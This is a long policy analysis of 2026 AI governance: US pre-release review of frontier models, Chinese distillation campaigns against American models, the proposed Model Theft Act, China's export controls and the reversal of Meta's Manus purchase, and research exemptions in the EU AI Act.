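The government had set up a gentler process ten days before it sent the letter. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. Agencies were to develop classified tests to identify "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, after which selected "trusted partners" can use the model early.

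The process is voluntary. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026), an analysis by lawyers from the firm that represented Legion, quotes the executive order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios reported that Sacks had insisted on this because he thought licensing would favour the largest laboratories. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. Developers can still decline to take part, but they might then face an order like the one against Anthropic.

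OpenAI followed a version of it within weeks, releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. It called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. In its settlement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, a share of its computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

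Officials finished the framework by 3 August but did not publish it. One told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the terms of participation and the participants' names, but not for the classified tests. In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, which suggests that at least one agency has more influence than the published documents show.

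In the autumn the White House also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force will commission a report from the President's science advisers and set up a system for laboratories to report hacks, safeguard failures and similar problems. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

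A reporting system would fix one weakness that the June dispute exposed, because officials would no longer have to learn of a bypass from a developer's business partner. But it would not make clear to developers which reports could lead to an export order.

### Proposals for a public standard

Anthropic is drafting one possible answer with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each safeguard failure by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June case would score low at least on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same results. This resembles the incremental-risk approach Hoefer describes, and it would give officials and developers a common vocabulary. But the companies would be writing the scale used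 to rate their own products, and a low score for one bypass is little evidence of how serious later ones will be.

Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could use a more familiar tool, a temporary control list entry in the 0Y521 series. The series covers items that BIS has not yet placed in a regular entry. Its entries normally lapse after a year unless BIS extends or replaces them. BIS used the series in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

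Such an entry would treat equally capable models alike, and every developer could read it. BIS would also have to take Chinese models into account, since a control on Fable 5 achieves less if Moonshot offers the same ability. But the entry would only identify the controlled item, so the dispute over whether using a model counts as exporting it would remain unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

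Rozenshtein wants Congress to go further and write a framework for deciding when the government may switch off a frontier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the order. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Sacks's objection deserves some weight, because a company worth $900 billion can afford a licensing process that would exhaust a start-up's resources. Kessler also told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the informal system also favors large companies. The government has shared its framework with a select group of companies, and independent developers have no obvious way to become trusted partners.

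Secrecy is a harder problem for any of these proposals. If the government publishes its exact tests, attackers can learn which abilities officials fear, and developers can train models to stay just below the limit, as Nvidia designed chips to stay below published thresholds. That is a reason to classify the test questions, but not to hide who decides, how long they may take, what evidence the developer can see or where it can appeal.

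## Training on a rival's model outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. This was an argument in the dispute over the June order for treating access to a model as an export. American companies often forbid distillation in their terms of service. A bill in Congress would make some breaches of those terms grounds for sanctions, so private contracts would partly determine which research counts as a security threat.

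### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation began as a way to improve small models. A developer trained a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigned to its possible outputs (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI).

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose the training text reads "the cat sat on the mat". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "mat" was the right word. In distillation, it also learns that the teacher gave "mat" 60 per cent, "sofa" 30 per cent and "floor" 10 per cent. Training then reduces the following quantity, where p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words:

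Loss = −Σ p × ln q

Two student models might both give "mat" 60 per cent. One gives "sofa" 30 and "floor" 10, like the teacher, and the other reverses those two figures. Ordinary training gives both a loss of 0.51 because it counts only the probability of "mat". Distillation gives the first student a loss of 0.90 and the second 1.12, so the second can still learn from the sentence.

Today people also use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which a developer sends prompts to a strong model, stores the answers and trains a weaker model on the pairs. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that outsiders have obtained full probabilities from the leading closed models, so they have to work with text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes some related uses, such as having the strong model remove errors from a dataset or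 grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem.

Much distillation is ordinary practice. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its best model into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers use distillation to train their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3.

Companies also distil their rivals' models. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models and keeping the industry competitive.

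### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of going far beyond ordinary practice. It reported that they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

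OpenAI described similar activity to a House committee that month and called it a "maturing ecosystem". Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who was behind it.

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable to build its new model Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. By then Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four weeks in total. That may have been long enough to gather data for the final stages of training, but Moonshot probably built most of K3 in other ways. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Kelley (2026) in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. In October Anthropic reported more industrial-scale attempts,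 aimed partly at Claude's reasoning, and added new safeguards.

These reports are good evidence that the campaigns were large, although outsiders cannot check the companies' figures. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the laboratories whose models were targeted.

### How much the Chinese models gained

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model improved. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 (examples of good answers used late in its training) at 6.4 billion tokens. Even a third of the extracted total would be about 8 to 21 times as much, though CNAS writes that it would exceed the R1 figure by "orders of magnitude".

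The three companies also did not take equal shares. The table divides Lambert's estimate among them, assuming that their exchanges were of similar length.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.6 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 31 to 82 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 118 to 314 billion | 18 to 49 |

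MiniMax could have rebuilt a large part of its late-stage training with that much material. DeepSeek's share was smaller than the dataset for a single one of its own earlier models. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek is nevertheless among China's strongest developers, and suggests that its use of Claude may have been closer to what Musk described as normal. (DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models, or run campaigns that nobody detected.)

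CNAS believes that distillation matters a great deal, but explains why nobody can yet say how much. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the extracted data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor either dataset, and a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores do not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, but this may be because programming skill is easier to extract or, equally, because Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

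CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. It argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it were useless. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". Epoch AI found that distillation improved one model's scores on particular benchmarks. This evidence supports the view that distillation helps, but a company would run such a campaign even if it saved only a few months or some computing costs.

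In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report has a classified annex and may draw on stronger evidence, but the public evidence does not justify a claim that broad. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public evidence does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

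### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that existing law mostly does not treat distillation as theft, though politicians often call it that. A distiller sees only the answers that the company chose to sell, and does not break in and download the weights. Copyright fits poorly because distillation does not copy the model's code, and US law does not recognise an AI system as an author. Distillation does not in itself use a patented method either.

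Trade secret law comes closer. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a company sue over mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could look up online one at a time. An AI company might likewise argue that millions of answers together reveal something no single customer could learn. But *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim over ordinary model answers would very probably fail.

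Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, which is different from hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but generally not people who misuse information they were allowed to see. A distiller that uses false accounts to return after the company has shut it out has a weaker defense. Sokhansanj argues that this deception is the clearest legal wrong in the reported campaigns and that policy should concentrate on it.

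Treating distillation itself as theft would make a thief of a student who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers, and would give AI companies something close to a property right in text that no person wrote. If the wrong is the deception, the government can pursue MiniMax's fraudulent accounts without deciding who owns the answers.

### NSTM-4 and the Model Theft Act

Kratsios set out the administration's position on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. He accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the administration would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them. It would also "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but he named none. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy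 (IAPS), another think tank, criticises the memorandum for this vagueness and for not addressing advanced chips, which laboratories need to make use of extracted data.

Congress had started work on penalties a week earlier, when Huizenga and Moolenaar (2026) introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", if the querying does any one of the following:

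- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violates terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

Under the bill, the model must belong to an American person or company. Training that follows the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is not an attack. The bill calls such training "a legitimate research method" in its opening statement of policy. It also lists weights among what attackers acquire, although a distiller never obtains them.

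Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. They need a rule like this because a laboratory accused of distillation is unlikely to hand over its training data. But honest research can produce the same signs. A university group building its own model might test a new American one on 20,000 programming problems in the week of its release. The group's queries would be numerous, uniform, concentrated on one ability and well timed for its own project, even if it never trained on any of the answers.

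The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and another 30 to report to Congress. It would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which could name individuals as well as organisations and stay online for up to five years. The bill provides no way to challenge an entry. The committee that controls the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add the attackers and any affiliates in which they own at least half. The President could also freeze their assets under IEEPA.

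The bill sets civil and criminal penalties for people who break its sanctions, such as an American company that keeps paying a blocked laboratory, but it does not make distillation a crime. Its literal text requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that take place after Commerce finishes its first assessment, so MiniMax would face no compulsory vote over the campaign Anthropic reported in February. The President could still impose sanctions for that campaign, and BIS can list the company under existing rules.

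The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after putting Commerce in charge instead of the State Department. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated the bill's cost at $35 million up to 2031. On 16 June its sponsor offered the whole text again, with the same definition of an attack, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

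The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Model Theft Act. The Act can become law with the defence bill only if negotiators included it in the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Otherwise it still has to pass the full House and the Senate.

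### Three users who break the same terms

Suppose an American provider sells access to a closed model in the United States, Germany and China, and its terms forbid customers to train other models on the closed model's answers. A start-up in Ohio, a university in Munich and a laboratory in Hangzhou each open an account in their own name. Each asks the closed model 50,000 programming questions and trains a small model on the answers.

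All three have carried out a model extraction attack, because they broke a term that specifically forbids this use, but the bill's consequences apply only to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. The Hangzhou laboratory qualifies because of its location. The Munich university qualifies because the definition also includes any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack. The start-up does not qualify, though it may be the provider's most direct competitor.

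The table compares the bill with two narrower definitions. CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" covers only large-scale extraction for a foreign adversary or for organisations under its control. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado wants Congress to limit the definition to cases that involve both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

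| Who breaks the terms | H.R. 8283 | CNAS's definition | Maldonado's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Ohio | An attack, but no sanctions | Not covered | Not covered |
| University in Munich | An attack; listing and sanctions possible | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory in Hangzhou | An attack; listing and sanctions possible | Covered if 50,000 questions count as large-scale | Not covered, because it used its real name |

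One reasonable argument for sparing the start-up is that the provider can sue it in an American court, whereas a judgment against the Hangzhou laboratory might be impossible to enforce. The government therefore has more reason to act against the laboratory. That argument hardly applies to the Munich university, since German courts also enforce contracts. Officials would probably have little interest in punishing the university, but the bill requires them to determine which foreign organisations have conducted attacks, and it sets no minimum size for an attack.

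Whether a university may train on a model's outputs depends on its contract with the provider. If the provider gives written permission, training on the answers to the same 50,000 questions is authorised. The university also does nothing wrong if it uses a second provider whose terms allow research. Terms of service change often, as Maldonado points out, so a doctoral student could collect half her data lawfully in March and the other half in breach of new terms in May.

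Publishing the results would not help her, because the fundamental research exclusion frees the finished paper and model from the EAR, but the bill addresses how she obtained her data. The bill also departs from ECRA's principle that controls should not depend on the underlying transaction, because it would let one party to the transaction define the test. That party would often also be the government's main source of evidence, since Commerce would depend on companies to report attacks voluntarily. A provider could forbid all training in its terms and then report only the customers it considered dangerous, or only those it considered competitors.

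### Sanctions and the interests of American laboratories

IAPS sees distillation as a way around the chip controls. A Chinese laboratory that lacks the computing power to develop an ability itself can extract part of it from an American model, whose servers produce the data. CNAS adds that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation bypasses those defences because it does not need the weights. Companies can block accounts, but only the government can penalise the laboratories behind the campaigns. IAPS therefore recommends considering both the Entity List and sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft.

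CNAS proposes to increase the pressure in stages. The government would first sanction the middlemen who sell access to American models and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese laboratories. It would freeze the laboratories' own assets only if they continued, which would give them a reason to stop. Just Security also argues that threatening sanctions is more useful than imposing them, and approves of the bill for leaving sanctions to the President's discretion.

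The Entity List is an awkward tool for this purpose, as CNAS admits. BIS does not treat answering a foreign customer's questions as an export, so an American company might still lawfully serve a laboratory that had been listed for excessive querying. CNAS wants the President to prohibit such services under IEEPA. Like the June order, that would raise the unsettled question of whether a model's answers are protected informational materials.

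Listing also seems to have had limited effect on Z.AI, which is still releasing strong models almost two years later. But American companies' own defences against distillation have reportedly helped slow it down.

Critics worry that rules against distillation could protect the leading American laboratories from competition. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the bill as a response to fears at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese copies would take their customers and undercut their prices. Those fears are commercial, even if the companies also have security concerns. Sokhansanj observes that these laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, published research and open-source software. If they could stop everyone else from learning from their models, AI would become more concentrated in a few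 companies.

He directs this warning at measures against distillation in general, especially any new property right in model outputs, and accepts the bill's sanctions as one possible tool. The objection is weaker against H.R. 8283 itself, because the bill does not target American competitors such as the Ohio start-up. It is stronger against an amendment IAPS wants, which would treat everyone identified under the bill as connected to significant trade secret theft so that the sanctions in the 2022 law could be used against them. Sokhansanj fears that if distillation is defined as trade secret theft for such purposes, the definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits, where the start-up could be a defendant.

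Maldonado supports passing the bill once Congress has narrowed it. She wants to replace terms of service as the test and add explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation on the attackers list. As written, the bill forbids Commerce to publish a company's confidential information in the list without permission, so the university in Munich might never learn what the provider had told officials. A summary would be a small burden on the government and would make a well-founded accusation against a Chinese laboratory harder to dismiss.

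Sanctions could also hurt American businesses that have nothing to do with distillation. The House report found that companies across the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. Just Security warns that if the President froze Moonshot's assets, American firms with products built on its models would face hard legal questions, and cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely. Sanctions also would not remove the extracted abilities from circulation. Once a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, other developers can distil that model freely, and the bill does not cover distillation from open models.

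*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation. Less drastic measures have broader support. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson 2026) describes a separate October proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies defend themselves. IAPS, CNAS and Sokhansanj all want companies to share more information about attacks, but companies hesitate because cooperating with competitors can break antitrust law.

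Sokhansanj also wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities and whether open models already provide them. CNAS thinks smaller controlled experiments could at least provide some reference points, but does not want policymakers to wait for the results.

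## China's export controls and the sale of Manus to Meta

On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved from China to Singapore the year before. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. American officials were then looking for ways to stop Chinese laboratories from extracting American models.

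### The Chinese rules and who applies them

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), it brought powers that had been spread among several ministries into one national framework. Units of the State Council, China's cabinet, share those powers with units of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The law covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and related technical data, as shown in the official English text in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It applies to giving a controlled item to a foreign person as well as sending it abroad, much like the American deemed export rule. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry used the law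 in August 2026 to tighten controls on drone-related items bound for the United States.

Most commercial AI falls under an older system, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Commerce Ministry draws it up with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need government approval to export restricted ones. Provincial authorities handled these approvals, according to the law firm Steptoe in 2020. Companies must get a first approval before they negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer, and a licence after signing the contract. Selling a patent, licensing a trade secret and providing technical services can all count as technology exports.

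Foreign purchases of companies go through a separate security review. An office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, runs the review and can order the parties to reverse a completed deal.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from the first Trump administration, with Microsoft and Oracle among the possible buyers. On 28 August the two ministries added 23 items to the restricted part of the catalogue in its first revision for 12 years, Gulf News reported. One was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes the software that chooses a TikTok user's next video.

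The new list named neither company, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the changes. But Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, soon told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the additions might cover ByteDance's technology, and advised the company to consider suspending its talks. ByteDance promised the next day to follow the new rules strictly, TechNode (2020) reported. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to regulate exports, make technology cooperation easier and protect national economic security.

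A buyer could have acquired TikTok's brand, staff and American users without a Chinese licence, but TikTok would have been worth much less without its recommendation algorithm. The catalogue therefore allowed Beijing to lower the price by refusing a licence, and in practice to block the sale. When the two governments agreed on a framework for TikTok in September 2025, a Chinese official said it would include licensing the algorithm.

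The entry defined the technology by its function and set no minimum performance, so it could also apply to a shopping website's recommendations. American officials, by contrast, have since exempted commercial recommender systems from the November 2026 chip rule.

### From Beijing to Singapore and back

Manus's developers built the AI agent in Beijing and Wuhan and released it in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. By the end of the year it reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing at 20 per cent a month. In late December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion and began adding the agent to its own products.

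In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry opened a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment. In March, officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. Quartz (2026), which relays these details from Reuters, adds that their former staff kept working in Meta's Singapore office. Meta said the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome.

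The NDRC's one-line decision in April prohibited a foreign acquisition of Manus and required all the parties to withdraw, without naming Meta or giving reasons (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). By June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (2026), Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji may now travel.

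The case began with a question about exports and ended under investment law. The Chinese government has published no finding that Manus exported restricted technology. Investment review was also difficult to apply, because it covers foreign investment in China and Manus was by then a Singapore company. O'Melveny notes that the NDRC referred to the purchase of the Manus "project" rather than of any legal entity, apparently to stress that it was concerned with the underlying Chinese business, not the corporate structure.

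### What Meta bought

Meta acquired code, a team of engineers, what those engineers knew, and a company with paying customers. Chinese law treats these differently.

| What passed to Meta | Chinese rule that might apply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code and patents | Technology catalogue | It had no entry for AI agents at the time |
| Know-how | Technology catalogue, as trade secrets or technical services | Hard to separate from an engineer's general skill |
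| People | Limits on leaving China | Most core staff had already left |
| The company | Foreign investment review | The company was in Singapore |

The closest catalogue entry was probably the other AI item from 2020, on "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology". It mainly covered speech recognition and similar ways of talking to a machine, so applying it to an agent that books flights or writes reports would have required a loose reading. Investment review avoided that problem because the NDRC did not have to show that any listed technology had left the country.

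If technology was exported, much of it probably left China when the team moved in the summer of 2025, and Meta's purchase only changed who owned it. The NDRC could make Meta give the company back, but Meta's engineers had already worked with the product for months, which is why The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* called the reversal complicated. The order was therefore better suited to deterring future sales than to recovering what Meta had learned.

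It is also doubtful that Manus held a strategic capability. Ji said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Meta already had access to models as good as these. Manus added software that divides a job into steps, picks a tool for each and tracks the results. The software was hard to build well, and customers paid for it, but OpenAI sold an agent with similar abilities. Manus would therefore score low under the incremental-risk approach that Hoefer describes.

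The Chinese government could answer that skill in making agents reliable carries over from one model to the next, and that Meta would not have paid $2 billion for something it could easily build. This is a fair point about commercial value, but it would also apply to most successful software companies.

The US firm Benchmark had relied on the opposite view of the product when it invested in Manus in 2025. Its lawyers reportedly concluded that American limits on investment in Chinese AI did not apply, partly because Manus built on other companies' models instead of training its own.

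### Why Beijing intervened

The NDRC gave no reasons for its order, so the available explanations come from others. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites the transfer of advanced technology to a foreign buyer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also cites data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China. Some observers saw the order as a bargaining chip for President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. If so, Beijing did not trade it away, since Meta was still unwinding the deal in June.

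*China's "AI ban" shakes the world* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, gives a franker account than any official has. In this account, Manus developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold both to Meta. A research institute at Fudan University compared this to bathing before going abroad, meaning that Manus tried to wash off its Chinese origins.

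That criticism leaves out why a founder might move. Fortune (2026) points out that AI founders who stay in China lose access to American money and chips, while those who leave now risk an investigation when they try to sell their companies. The US chip controls are therefore one reason companies like Manus leave. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". But Fortune expects some founders to start their companies abroad, in which case Beijing would keep today's firms but lose some future ones.

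The government has since moved to catch such cases earlier. Bloomberg reported in April that officials were considering requiring AI companies to get approval before raising money from American investors, and had already warned ByteDance and Moonshot. New State Council rules on overseas investment followed on 1 July. Rong explains that these rules govern what companies do with their staff and shares, while the technology catalogue identifies the assets the state wants to keep.

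### Limits on AI staff

China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. In September it began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying these Bloomberg reports, says the sale of Manus increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and the number of people affected is unknown.

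Rules that took effect on 15 September broadened the grounds for exit bans of this kind. Officials may stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). According to *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026), people who break technology export rules can also be barred from leaving, and analysts worry about how broad the wording is. Kyodo, in a report carried by the Thai news site RYT9, said that the rules extend to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies and that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

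American export law has no equivalent to China's travel restrictions, so engineers can go abroad even if they have extensive technical knowledge. China's restrictions directly address the spread of know-how, which licensing code can't prevent, but they also restrict people who may not intend to pass anything on. For example, a DeepSeek researcher could be free to publish a paper but still need permission to travel to Sydney to present it.

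### Open models under the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington was developing. Semafor pointed to a drawback for China, which has promoted its open models to poorer countries as an alternative to expensive American ones.

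The proposal that followed was milder. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. By Rong's account, exporting a large model would require a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
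- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first number is the same as in the American control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, and it too becomes a worse guide to ability as methods improve. The parameter limit is no better, since Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, which is well below the limit, matches models above it. The ranking test follows ability, but a developer cannot know before release whether its model will rank tenth or eleventh, and a rival's launch could change the ranking a week later.

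Other restrictions in the draft depend on the training data or the use. Companies could not export a model of any size if they had trained it on what the state classes as "core data". They also could not export high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, or AI technology for generating and altering malicious code.

In CCTV News's transcript of the briefing (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a model through an app or a programming interface is therefore not an export. American law has left that question open. The table applies the draft and the 2025 American rule to a model above the thresholds.

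| What the developer does | China's October 2026 draft | US rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a Brazilian bank use the model online | Not covered | Not covered |
| Runs it on its own servers in São Paulo | Licence needed, but can be automatic | Licence exception if storage is secure |
| Gives the bank the closed weights | Licence needed | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence needed, but automatic | No licence |
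| Lets the bank copy weights it has already published | Not covered | Not covered |

Chinese and American rules on first publication differ little in practice so far. Companies in China have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. According to *What is the "China AI ban" about?* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences within a week. But a Chinese developer, unlike an American one, has to tell the government before it publishes weights, and Chinese officials can stop granting licences automatically.

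The draft would also close the gap that the Manus sale exposed. It would restrict agents that can coordinate at least 60 others at once and meet set standards of speed and consistency. In July 2025, Manus advertised a feature with more than 100 agents. Companies would also have to register when a foreign party takes control of the owner of listed Chinese technology, so officials would learn of such a sale before it closed.

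### How the Chinese test compares with the American ones

The thresholds in China's draft apply to every country, but the ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The draft would therefore favour friendly countries, although Yuyuan Tantian argues that it applies to everyone while Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals.

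The NDRC claimed more authority over foreign companies than BIS usually does, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. The EAR apply to every item of American origin anywhere in the world, and in June Lutnick's order covered every foreign user of two models. The NDRC relied on where a company's founders and technology came from, without identifying a controlled item. Founders cannot easily tell whether their company still counts as Chinese under that approach, whereas they can check a chip against a published limit.

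The October draft is more open than much recent American practice. The ministry consulted companies beforehand, gave numbers and allowed a month for comments, although registration began immediately. BIS put its November chip rule into effect before receiving any comments, and Commerce sent the June order as a private letter.

The Manus order compares badly even with that letter, which at least cited its legal grounds. Legion LegalTech could also challenge the letter in court, whereas investment security review decisions are final under Chinese law. American investment reviews are secretive too, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against its purchase of four wind farm projects.

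## Research exemptions and size thresholds in AI safety laws

Chinese and American export controls apply when technology reaches a foreign country or a foreign person. AI safety laws also apply to developers who work and sell only at home, but they mostly impose lighter duties, such as testing and reporting. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute to identify the most powerful models. The two American laws also consider the developer's annual revenue, which export controls do not.

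### Research and military work under the EU AI Act

One of the EU AI Act's two research exemptions, in *Article 2*, covers models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give the example of models that researchers build to study AI safety. They think a company that uses AI to speed up work on its next product should not qualify.

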